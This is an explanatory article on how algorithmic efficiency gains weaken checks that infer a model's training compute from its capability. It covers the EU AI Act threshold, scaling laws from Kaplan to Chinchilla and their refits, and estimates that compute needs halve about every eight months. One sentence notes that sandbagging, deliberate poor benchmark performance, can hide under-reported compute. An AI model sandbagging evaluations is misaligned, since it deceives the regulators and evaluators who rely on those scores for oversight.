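# How gains in algorithmic efficiency weaken checks of training compute against model capability

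## How a model's ability is used to check its reported training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence model. Some developers publish this number and others keep it secret. It matters in research and also in law, because the European Union attaches legal duties to models trained with more than a certain amount.

In a capability-based compute check, an outsider tests a developer's reported training compute against what the model can do. More compute generally produces a more able model, so researchers can plot ability against training compute for models whose compute they know, and use the plot to estimate the compute behind any other model. A developer who reports far less than the estimate may have under-reported.

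This check becomes less reliable as developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computation. Estimates based on a plot of older models then overstate the compute used to train newer ones, so honest developers appear to have underreported it. Whether the check is worth running depends on how fast that overstatement grows and how well anyone can estimate it.

### Counting the operations

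A language model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer feeds the model text in short pieces called tokens (words or parts of words) and adjusts the parameters so that the model better predicts each next token. Almost all of this work is multiplying and adding numbers that can have fractional parts, and each of these calculations is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP.

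FLOP measures an amount of computing work, and FLOP per second measures a machine's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, or 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that speed. About 53,000 such chips would have to run at full speed for a week to reach 10^25 FLOP, the figure in the EU's law.

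For most language models a short rule gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The factor of six is the approximate number of operations that training performs per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, the computer multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations. The backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters, takes about four. Half of these carry the prediction error back through the network, and the other half calculate the change to each parameter.

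Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, applied the rule to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A detailed count gives 4.06 × 10^25, about 7% more. The rule leaves out some operations that grow with the length of the text, but these stay small unless training relies mostly on very long passages. For mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the rule counts only the active parameters.

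A second method estimates training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the hours of use, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they actually reached. That share is hard to determine from outside. Erben and colleagues put it between 20% and 60% for language models, and note that the two methods can disagree by a factor of two without any dishonesty.

Both methods need inputs that the developer holds. A regulator can ask for both estimates and compare them, but a developer who falsifies the inputs consistently will pass. Cloud companies could supply independent records, though the regulator may lack the legal power to demand them, and some developers own their data centres. A check that starts from the model's ability needs only access to the model.

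### Measuring ability

The most basic measure is the loss, which training reduces. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in ten would have a loss of 2.3, and one that always gave it one in five would have a loss of 1.6. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so these two models have perplexities of 10 and 5. Lower is better for both measures. Training loss is measured on the text used in training, and test loss on text that the developer held back. Test loss is the better guide to ability because a model can memorise some of its training text.

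Few users care about loss itself, and many commercial services do not return the probabilities an outsider needs to calculate it. The alternative is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU, for example, is a collection of multiple-choice exam questions across dozens of subjects.

Benchmark scores correlate less closely with compute than loss does. Erben and colleagues report a weak correlation between compute and performance averaged over many tasks, and consider compute an unreliable predictor of performance on any single task. Scores also change with the wording of the prompt, and a developer can raise them by training on similar questions.

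Training after the main run also weakens the link between training compute and capability. Developers first train a model on a huge body of text (pre-training), then refine it on examples and feedback (post-training). Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training enhancements can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, while fine-tuning has usually used around 1% of the pre-training compute. That share has grown in some cases, and Erben and colleagues put it at about 20% for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. A benchmark score measures the finished model, so it includes gains that took very little compute.

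### Scaling laws, reference curves and better methods

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size and its training data, and so from its training compute. In its simplest form it is a power law,

loss ≈ *a* × *C*^(−*b*)

where *C* is training compute and researchers estimate the constants *a* and *b* from experiments. Each doubling of compute then cuts the loss by the same percentage. The formula can be run in either direction: a developer puts in a compute budget and predicts the loss, and a checker puts in the loss and solves for the compute.

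A checker fits a reference curve to models whose training compute is known. The curve relates training compute to ability, which may be measured by loss or a benchmark score. A model's implied compute is the training compute that the curve gives for its score, and its declared compute is the figure that the developer reports.

A reference curve reflects the methods of the models it is based on. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, describes better methods as shifting this curve. With compute on the horizontal axis and ability on the vertical, a better algorithm or better data shifts the whole curve to the left, because models need less compute to reach the same ability. The size of the shift is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the better method cuts the compute needed for the same performance. For example, a method that reaches a given loss with 10^24 FLOP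 when its predecessor needed 3 × 10^24 has a compute-equivalent gain of three.

Multiplying a model's actual training compute by this gain gives its effective compute, the amount the older method would have needed to reach the same capability. Effective compute is therefore meaningful only when the older method used as the baseline is stated. Epoch AI also points out that a better method may change the curve's slope as well as its position. In that case the gain is scale-dependent, meaning it differs between small and large training runs.

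A reference curve converts a score into the compute that the methods behind the curve would have needed to reach it. Implied compute is therefore an estimate of effective compute, with those methods as the baseline. It matches actual compute only when the model under test was trained with equally efficient methods.

### Who declares training compute

The EU's AI Act gives developers a legal reason to state their compute and, in some cases, a reason to understate it. Under Article 51, a general-purpose AI model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

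Article 52 requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. According to the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the notification should state the compute in FLOP to two significant figures, accurate to within 30%, and describe how the developer estimated it.

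Developers of models below the threshold must also document the computational resources used in training, under Annex XI, and Article 53 requires them to give that documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. Open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026. Article 101 caps the fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and also allows them for incorrect or misleading answers to the Commission's requests for information.

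A developer that used slightly more than 10^25 FLOP to train a model can therefore save a good deal of work by reporting a figure slightly below that. Erben and colleagues list under-reporting as one of two main ways of evading the rules, along with leaving a model undeclared. One of the remedies they discuss is inferring compute from performance.

Article 51 of the Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary in the light of developments such as "algorithmic improvements". A reference curve also needs to be updated as algorithms improve.

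### The check and the direction of its error

A capability-based compute check has three steps:

1. Measure the model's ability, by its loss on a standard text or its score on a set of benchmarks.
2. Find that ability on a reference curve and read off the implied compute.
3. Divide the implied compute by the declared compute, and ask the developer for an explanation if the ratio is too large.

The checker chooses a tolerance, which is the factor by which the reported compute and the compute estimated from the model's ability may differ before the checker asks questions. The tolerance cannot be close to one, because two honest counts of the same training run can differ by a factor of two and benchmark scores scatter widely around any curve.

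In a hypothetical case, a developer declares 2 × 10^24 FLOP for a new model, a fifth of the EU threshold. A checker runs the benchmarks and uses a reference curve to estimate the model's training compute from its scores. The estimate is 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is eight times the declared figure and above the threshold.

Suppose a developer reports using 2 × 10^24 FLOP, but the checker's curve gives 1.6 × 10^25 for a model of that ability. The developer may have reported only an eighth of the true figure, but an outdated curve could produce the same gap. Researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given ability halves roughly every eight months, an interval called the halving time. At that rate, if the curve is two years old, the compute needed has halved three times since the checker fitted it. An up-to-date developer would then need only 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and the report could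 be true.

The factor by which a reference curve overstates compute because methods have improved since its fitting is called drift. Here the drift is eight. In general,

implied compute ÷ declared compute = gain over the curve's methods × factor of under-reporting

and the checker can measure only the left-hand side. An eightfold gap is equally compatible with a gain of eight and an honest report, with no gain and an eightfold lie, or with a gain of four and a report of half the true figure.

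A newer curve removes the drift and still leaves a problem. The table compares three invented developers who all declare 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Developer | Actual compute (FLOP) | Implied by a two-year-old curve | Implied by a new curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest, current methods | 2 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^25 (8 times declared) | 2 × 10^24 (equal to declared) |
| Under-reporter, two-year-old methods | 1.6 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^25 (8 times declared) | 2 × 10^24 (equal to declared) |
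| Under-reporter, current methods | 1.6 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^26 (64 times declared) | 1.6 × 10^25 (8 times declared) |

The honest developer looks suspicious under the old curve but not under the new one. The under-reporter whose methods are two years behind also passes under the new curve. No curve could separate these two, because their models have the same ability and their declarations are the same. The under-reporter who uses current methods can be detected with the new curve.

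Drift therefore only raises implied compute, so as a curve ages, a growing number of honest developers appear to under-report. Inefficient methods lower implied compute and can hide a false report, as can deliberately performing poorly on the benchmarks, which researchers call sandbagging.

Some honest developers will fail the check even against a new curve. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Under the Commission's guidelines, the compute used to train the larger model need not count towards the small model's total. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. For such a model, a reference curve fitted to ordinary models would imply roughly thirty times the compute that the developer could lawfully declare.

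A checker can allow for drift by widening the tolerance. With a tolerance of eight, a check against the two-year-old curve no longer flags the honest developer in the table, but it also fails to flag the under-reporter who used two-year-old methods and left out seven-eighths of the true figure. Alternatively, the checker can keep the tolerance narrow and stop using the curve once drift alone would use up that tolerance. The time from fitting the curve to that point is its usable period, and its length depends on the halving time.

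## 2020 to 2022: the first scaling laws and the first one to be replaced

Researchers first measured a halving time in image recognition, using the performance of AlexNet as the fixed level of ability. AlexNet is the 2012 network that set off the wave of interest in neural networks. It labels photographs from a collection called ImageNet, and for 79.1% of the test photographs, the right label is among its five best guesses.

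Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured how much compute later networks needed to match AlexNet's score. They retrained most of these networks from public code and calculated compute by multiplying the operations per photograph, the number of photographs in a pass through the data, and the number of passes needed to match AlexNet. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet because it took 22 times fewer passes and half as many operations per pass. At that rate, the compute needed halved about every 16 months over seven years.

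The 44-fold figure is sensitive to small choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final score after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if training had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Progress also differed between tasks. In machine translation, the compute needed to reach a fixed score fell 61-fold in three years. Hernandez and Brown thought that 44 was probably too low as a measure of overall progress, because their method measures gains only after a system has first reached a given ability. It cannot show how much compute the methods of 2011 would have needed to match AlexNet.

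In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) fitted a formula to published ImageNet results, without retraining any models. The formula predicts accuracy from training compute, the number of training images and the year of publication. The effect of the year shows how much accuracy improves when compute and data stay the same. Dividing it by the effect of compute gives the compute-equivalent gain. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy halved every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

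Part of the difference from 16 months comes from the choice of ability level. AlexNet's score is low enough that older designs can also reach it with more compute, so better methods save less there. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate a halving time of 7.7 months for networks that label 60% of photographs correctly at the first guess, and less than one month at 88%.

A two-year-old curve drifts by a factor of 2.8 if the halving time is 16 months, and by a factor of 6.3 if it is nine months. The ends of the confidence interval give factors of roughly 2 and 64, a range too wide for a checker to choose a sensible tolerance.

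### The first scaling law for language models

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first influential scaling law for language models. The team trained Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, ranging in size from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. Loss was proportional to *C*^(−0.05), where *C* is training compute, so each doubling of compute cut the loss by about 3.4%.

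Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so a developer can use the same amount to train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best number of parameters grew with training compute *C* as *C*^0.73 and the best number of tokens as *C*^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer should therefore make the model about 5.4 times larger and train it on only 1.9 times as much text.

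Developers followed these scaling laws by making models larger without adding training text. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Gopher, from Google's DeepMind, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on the same amount of text, and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and was trained on slightly less.

### Chinchilla

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models, the largest with more than 16 billion parameters, and found a different rule. Parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate, each as about *C*^0.5. With ten times the compute, a model should be about 3.2 times larger and trained on about 3.2 times as much text.

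They estimated this in three ways, one of which was to fit a formula for the loss:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text can't be predicted with certainty. The term with *N* is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the term with *D* is the extra loss from limited training data. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

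For a fixed *C*, raising *N* means lowering *D*. The loss is lowest when a 1% increase in either would reduce it by the same amount. The best *N* therefore grows as *C*^(β/(α+β)) and the best *D* as *C*^(α/(α+β)). The fitted values give exponents of about 0.46 and 0.54, and the exponents from the other two estimates were closer to equal.

To test the rule, they trained a model called Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher. It had a quarter of Gopher's parameters (70 billion) and more than four times its training text (1.4 trillion tokens). Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, against 60.0% for Gopher, and did better in 51 of the 57 subjects. The models differed in a few other ways, such as Chinchilla's better optimiser (the procedure that updates the parameters), but the split between parameters and text was the main difference.

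### Why the first law was off

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters. Developers usually raise it gradually during a warm-up period and then lower it. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same long schedule for every model, so short runs ended before the learning rate had come down.

*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) tested this explanation with more than 900 training runs and found that it accounted for little of the discrepancy. The researchers started with a set-up close to the original and corrected one thing at a time, on two collections of web text. The table gives the exponent for the best number of parameters after each correction.

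| Set-up | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Close to the original | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Last layer's operations included | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Warm-up matched to model size | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Batch size and learning rate tuned, without decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The starting values are above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues had adjusted their raw exponent of 0.88 for the effect of large batches. A batch is the text a model processes before each update.

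The biggest single correction is to count the compute used by the last layer, which turns the network's internal state into a probability for every possible token. Kaplan and colleagues left it out, which omitted about 10% of the compute for the larger models in the experiment and about 90% for the smallest. This made small models look much smaller and less compute-intensive than they were, so the best model size seemed to rise more steeply with compute than it did.

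The warm-up distorted the small runs too. It lasted 3,000 updates, or about 1.6 billion tokens, whatever the size of the model. Small models had to train past it before they could learn efficiently, so they used more text than they otherwise would have. Large batches added to the problem, because the small models finished training after only a few hundred updates.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) reached a similar answer mostly by calculation. Kaplan and colleagues had not counted embedding parameters, the table that converts each token into numbers the network can process. Pearce and Song started from the Chinchilla formula, left out those parameters, and simulated models of the sizes used in the 2020 experiments. The exponent came out between 0.74 and 0.78, close to the original 0.73. They then trained five tiny models and got 0.49 when they counted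 all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. Embeddings are a negligible share of the parameters in large models, so the omission matters only when a law fitted to small models is applied to large ones.

A checker would usually have to extrapolate from small runs, and a good fit at small scale is weak reassurance that the extrapolation will hold. Porian and colleagues plotted the best loss against compute for both the original set-up and the fully corrected one, and the two curves nearly coincided. The long warm-up and large batches had raised the loss, leaving the last layer out of the count had lowered the compute figure, and the two errors happened to cancel. The largest of those runs used about 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP, and training Gopher took roughly 20,000 times more.

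### Errors in the replacement

The Chinchilla formula also had a fitting problem. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted it in *Chinchilla Scaling* and got noticeably different values: E = 1.82, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart.

The original paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which alone inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The larger fault was that Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the fitting errors over the data points instead of adding them, which made their software stop before it found the best values. One of the lead authors confirmed this. The early stop also explains their suspiciously narrow confidence interval for one exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, which would have taken some 600,000 training runs to justify.

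The published values implied that the best model is trained on about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla was trained on 20. The refit gives about 20, in line with the other two estimates, so the rule that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion still holds.

The refit roughly triples the compute implied by a loss of 2.0, from about 8 × 10^22 FLOP under the original values to about 2.5 × 10^23, assuming the best split between parameters and text. Both estimates use the same experiments and formula.

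Researchers are still changing the scaling-law formula. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different one and compares it with the Chinchilla formula on predictions far outside the fitted range. The new formula's error was about a sixth of Chinchilla's in one test (1.57 against 9.82) and nearly equal to it in another (2.32 against 2.46).

### How much compute a given loss implies

When compute *C* is split optimally between parameters and training text, the loss above the floor *E* in the Chinchilla formula falls as *C*^(−γ), with γ = αβ/(α+β). The originally published values of α and β give γ = 0.154, and the refit gives 0.178. Porian and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to their own runs and got about 0.1.

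Inverting the formula magnifies these apparently small disagreements. If a model's excess loss is 10% lower than that of a model whose compute is known, an exponent of 0.178 implies that it took 1.8 times as much compute, 0.154 implies 2.0 times, and 0.1 implies 2.9 times.

Some of the variation comes from the fitting, as the two values for the Chinchilla data show. The rest could come from the text, the range of compute or the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, and nobody has separated these causes cleanly. The tokeniser matters because longer tokens are harder to predict, so a model that uses them has a higher loss per token even if it is no less able. Kaplan and colleagues warned that the constants in their law have no fundamental meaning for this reason. Under their exponent of 0.05, a tokeniser that raised the loss by 5% would lower the implied compute by a factor of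 2.7. A checker can therefore use a reference curve based on loss only if they measure the new model on the same text and correct for its tokeniser.

Estimates of compute from loss are even less precise for large models, because most of their loss is the floor. The refitted formula gives Gopher a loss of 2.00, of which only 0.18 is above the floor. At that loss, a 1% error in the measured loss changes the implied compute by a factor of about 1.8.

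### Checking Chinchilla against the older rule

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much compute the new rule saved. Training Gopher took about 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP. Under the refit, a model with 47 billion parameters and 890 billion training tokens would reach the same loss with half that compute. The original values give a saving of about a factor of three. Megatron-Turing NLG was even more oversized, and the refit gives a factor of three for it. A saving of two to four times is a reasonable estimate for the largest models of the time.

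Suppose that in March 2022 a checker had a reference curve fitted to models that followed the older rule, and DeepMind accurately declared Chinchilla's training compute as 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, calculated by the six-times rule. The estimate from the curve would be between 1.2 × 10^24 and 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. If the checker accepted gaps of up to a factor of two, it would question an honest developer for almost any estimate in that range.

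Refitting the curve in February 2022 would not have helped, because every large model available for the fit had the same inefficiency. From the start, the curve described what developers were doing rather than the least compute needed to reach a given capability. A developer who had found a better split of compute between model size and training data in 2020 would have seemed to be under-reporting its compute, even against a newly fitted curve.

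A checker who assumed that algorithms improve at a steady rate would not have anticipated this saving. At the 16-month halving time found in image recognition, a two- to fourfold saving in compute equals 16 to 32 months of progress. One paper made it available to every developer at once, without new hardware. The saving also grows with scale, because the two rules diverge as compute budgets rise, so a single correction factor would have been too large for small models and too small for the largest ones.

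## 2024: the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months

At the start of 2024, a checker who wanted a halving time for language models had to use one from image recognition. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), by a team from Epoch AI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, then estimated that the compute language models needed for a given performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. Like Erdil and Besiroglu in their work on ImageNet, the team fitted a formula containing the date to published results and did not retrain any models.

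The study appeared as a preprint in March 2024 and as a paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, later that year. Both abstracts give a halving time of about eight months, but the range around that figure is much wider in the NeurIPS version.

### The data

Ho and colleagues gathered about 410 models from 226 papers. Each model had a perplexity on at least one of three standard texts: Penn Treebank, WikiText-2 and WikiText-103. Both WikiText collections come from Wikipedia and share the same test articles, but WikiText-103 has far more training text. Researchers have reported perplexity on these texts for over a decade, so it is one of the few measures that cover both the recurrent networks of 2012 and modern Transformers.

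The fit uses each model's perplexity, publication date, number of parameters and training text size. About 231 models were usable. Of these, 103 were Transformers, and most of the others were recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time. Ho and colleagues left out distilled models, pruned models and models that look up stored text while predicting, because they expected these to scale differently. In the main analysis, they kept at most three models per paper to avoid counting one team's similar results many times.

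Most of the models are small by current standards. About 80% of those with known training compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP. The EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP is a thousand times the top of that range, so a regulator who applies the eight-month figure near the threshold is extrapolating far beyond most of the data.

### Putting the date into the scaling law

Ho and colleagues started from the Chinchilla formula and replaced the number of parameters, *N*, and the amount of training text, *D*, with "effective" versions that grow as methods improve:

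effective parameters = *N* × e^(*g*N × *t*)

effective data = *D* × e^(*g*D × *t*)

Here *t* is the number of years since a reference date, and *g*N and *g*D are yearly growth rates. If developers train a model of the same size on the same amount of text five years later, the formula treats it as a larger model trained on more text with the old methods.

The halving time follows in a few steps. Two models have the same loss if they have the same effective parameters and the same effective data. As *t* increases, a developer can therefore reduce *N* by a factor of e^(*g*N × *t*) and *D* by a factor of e^(*g*D × *t*) without losing performance. Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, so it falls by the product of the two factors, and the growth rates add:

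halving time = ln 2 ÷ (*g*N + *g*D)

Likewise, if the number of parameters needed halves every T1 months and the amount of data needed halves every T2 months, the compute needed halves every 1 ÷ (1/T1 + 1/T2) months.

Ho and colleagues calculated the growth rates from other estimates. For data, they estimated how much the loss term falls each year and the exponent that describes how it falls as the training text grows, then divided the first by the second. In the March version these were 0.036 and 0.040, which gives a growth rate of 0.90 a year, so the data needed halves about every nine months. For parameters the values were 0.004 and 0.068, so the parameters needed halve only about every 12 years. Together they give a halving time of 8.7 months for compute. The published median, 8.4 months, comes from refitting the formula to 100 random resamples of the data (bootstrapping).

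Dividing by such a small exponent makes the result sensitive to small changes in it. In the NeurIPS version, the yearly effect for data barely changed, from 0.036 to 0.038, but the exponent fell from 0.040 to 0.030. The same arithmetic gives a halving time of 6.6 months instead of 8.7.

The split between parameters and data is even less certain. In the March version, neither yearly effect was statistically distinguishable from zero, because fits with a larger effect for one had a smaller effect for the other. Only the combined rate was reasonably stable. The study therefore gives little evidence about whether developers got better at using parameters or at using data, and it can't separate better algorithms from better training text.

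### Choosing among 90 formulas

This kind of formula can reasonably take many forms. Progress might apply to parameters, data or both. Each test text might have its own constants or its own rate of progress. Better methods might also change the exponents instead of multiplying the effective parameters and data. Ho and colleagues wrote 15 such structures and fitted each with six strengths of regularisation, a penalty that discourages large coefficients, for a total of about 90 specifications.

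Ho and colleagues compared these structures by leave-one-out cross-validation. They fitted a formula to every language model except one, predicted the omitted model's loss, repeated this for each model and averaged the squared errors. In the NeurIPS version, the best structure had an error of about 0.042. They preferred another, with an error of about 0.048, because it had fewer coefficients and gave a single rate of progress for all three texts. The preferred structure's predictions accounted for about 91% of the variation in the held-out results.

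The same formula without progress over time had an error of about 0.063, which is good evidence that something did improve. The comparison was much less useful for choosing between kinds of progress, because formulas with quite different assumptions predicted almost equally well and implied different halving times.

One type of formula allowed progress only through changing exponents, which would make the gain depend on the scale of training. It predicted about as badly as formulas with no progress, so Ho and colleagues left this kind of progress out of their preferred formula. But they warned that some real innovations probably help more at large scale than at small scale.

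### Why the published range widened

The March abstract gives a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months, and the NeurIPS abstract gives a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months. A 90% interval is normally narrower than a 95% interval for the same estimate, so the uncertainty grew by more than a direct comparison of the two ranges suggests.

Much of the difference between the two ranges comes from reporting a different quantity. The range of 5 to 14 months (4.5 to 14.3 before rounding) comes from the preferred formula alone, so it covers only the uncertainty that remains if that formula is right. The range of 2 to 22 months (1.7 to 22.5) pools the results of many formulas, so it also covers uncertainty about which one is right. The March version also had a pooled estimate, but not in its abstract. The table compares equivalent estimates, using 95% intervals.

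| Halving time in months | March version | NeurIPS version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preferred formula | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 (2.4 to 14.8) |
| Pooled across formulas | 7.8 (1.5 to 17.6) | 7.5 (0.9 to 24.6) |

Two changes explain the remaining differences. Ho and colleagues corrected errors in the data, which helped move the preferred estimate from 8.4 to 6.1 months. For NeurIPS they also pooled each structure only once, at its best regularisation strength, which gave more weight to structures that disagreed with the best-performing ones. In March they had pooled the ten best combinations of structure and strength, which could include the same structure several times.

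The NeurIPS paper describes 1.7 to 22.5 months as a 90% interval in its abstract but as a 95% interval in another passage. The 90% is probably right, since a footnote gives a wider interval of 0.9 to 24.6 months for the same pooled estimate. Ho and colleagues also say they are sceptical of the very short halving times.

"About eight months" in the NeurIPS version is therefore the pooled median of 7.5, and the preferred formula gives something faster. Other choices moved the result again:

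| Change to the preferred formula (NeurIPS version) | Median halving time in months | Interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6.1 | 3.3 to 11.3 (90%) |
| Add a floor to the loss | 5.4 | 2.4 to 10.8 (90%) |
| Correct for the size of the vocabulary | 5.5 | 2.6 to 11.8 (90%) |
| Allow for similarity between models from one paper | 4.5 | 1.5 to 9.9 (90%) |
| Count repeated passes over the text as extra data | 3.0 | 0.9 to 22.0 (95%) |
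| Count repeated passes, with diminishing returns | 3.4 | 0.9 to 10.9 (95%) |

All of these medians are shorter than eight months, but a more direct method gave longer halving times. Ho and colleagues selected models with about the same loss as Megatron-LM, a 2019 language model, and plotted their training compute against date. This gave a halving time of 11.7 months, and repeating it at the loss of a later model, ALiBi, gave 16.6. Each trend line runs through only a handful of models, and the result depends on the loss level chosen. In the March version, three such lines had given 14.9, 5.9 and 6.9 months.

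### From halving times to drift

If the compute needed for a given performance halves every h months, it falls by a factor of 2^(12/h) each year. The square of that factor is how far a two-year-old reference curve has drifted.

| Halving time | Where it comes from | Yearly factor | Drift after two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 22 months | Slow end, NeurIPS version | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 14 months | Slow end, March version | 1.8 | 3.3 |
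| 8 months | Central estimate | 2.8 | 8 |
| 5 months | Fast end, March version | 5.3 | 28 |
| 2 months | Fast end, NeurIPS version | 64 | about 4,100 |

The developer declared an eighth of the compute that a two-year-old curve implied. Better methods explain the whole gap if the halving time is eight months, but only a factor of 2.1 if it is 22 months, which leaves a factor of almost four unexplained. Both halving times lie inside the published interval, so a checker can't tell from the study whether to question the developer.

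The yearly factor is also an average over more than a decade, and progress was uneven. In the NeurIPS version, switching to the Transformer gave a compute-equivalent gain of 9.6 at a training compute of 10^25 FLOP (90% interval 4.3 to 34.5), which is nearly two years of average progress. When Ho and colleagues tested for changes in the rate, they found a marked difference only between the years before and after the start of 2017, though they noted that their method had too little statistical power to find smaller changes. Anyone checking compute against capability needs the rate since their curve was fitted, and the long-run average is a rough guide to that rate. Ho and colleagues do use the average to extrapolate a total gain of 22,000 times between 2014 and 2023.

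### What the estimate leaves out

Ho and colleagues measured progress in pre-training only, so their estimate leaves out post-training and prompting methods such as asking a model to reason step by step. Benchmark scores reflect gains from these methods, so, all else equal, a reference curve based on benchmarks would drift faster than the eight-month figure suggests.

The eight-month figure is based on perplexity on Wikipedia articles and Penn Treebank, which is a narrow test and doesn't measure benchmark ability. A developer who gets better at choosing training text for mathematics or programming might lower this perplexity very little. The data also stop in 2023, before reasoning models spread, so anyone who uses the figure in December 2026 is assuming that the rate has held for another three years.

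Some of the measured progress may not be progress in efficiency. The preferred formula implies that a year of better methods cuts perplexity by about 10%, and changes in test conditions can have effects that large or larger. In one experiment that Ho and colleagues cite, including Wikipedia and other high-quality sources in a fixed amount of training text cut the WikiText perplexity of a 1.3-billion-parameter model from 8.27 to 5.59. That equals more than three years of progress at the average rate. Splitting words into smaller pieces cut the perplexity of one recurrent network by about 30%. Longer contexts, which give the model more preceding text to use, may have produced a yearly reduction in loss 10% to 60% as large as the one from better algorithms.

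Ho and colleagues argue that most of these effects add noise without changing the trend. An artefact would have to grow year after year to be mistaken for steady progress, and they think 10% a year is too much to explain that way. This seems reasonable for preprocessing but less convincing for context length, which did grow steadily. However, the ability to use longer contexts could fairly count as algorithmic progress.

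### Whitfill's objection

The formula uses the same efficiency for every developer at a given date. Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this is hard to believe and can bias the result. Some companies have better methods than others in the same year, and companies choose how much compute and text to use after seeing how well their methods work in smaller experiments.

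If the developers with the best methods also train on the most text, the fit attributes their models' low losses entirely to the text, even though the methods are partly responsible. The estimated exponent on data is then too high. The rate of progress is the yearly effect divided by that exponent, so the estimated rate is too low. If those developers instead use less text than their rivals, the exponent is too low and the rate too high.

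Whitfill finds both patterns plausible. Firms with the largest datasets often also have the best engineers, but a firm whose methods already put it ahead has less reason to pay for more data.

To see how large the bias could be, Whitfill simulated it with the dataset sizes and dates from the original study. The simulated developers differed at random in efficiency, and the true rate of progress was 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when efficiency and dataset size had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. These estimates depend on how much the simulated developers differ, and Whitfill advises against taking the exact figures seriously.

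Experiments also hint that the bias makes progress look faster than it was. This kind of bias can't arise when one team varies the amount of text and keeps the methods fixed. The exponent on data in the refitted Chinchilla formula, which comes from such experiments, is 0.37, while Ho and colleagues got about 0.04. If the experimental value is right and the yearly effect stays the same, they overstated the rate of progress by a factor of about nine.

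Applied to the growth rate, that factor would lengthen the halving time from eight months to 72, and the compute needed for a given performance would fall by a factor of only 1.12 a year. A two-year-old reference curve would overstate compute by about a quarter. Drift would then be minor, and an eightfold gap between implied and declared compute would be a serious reason for suspicion.

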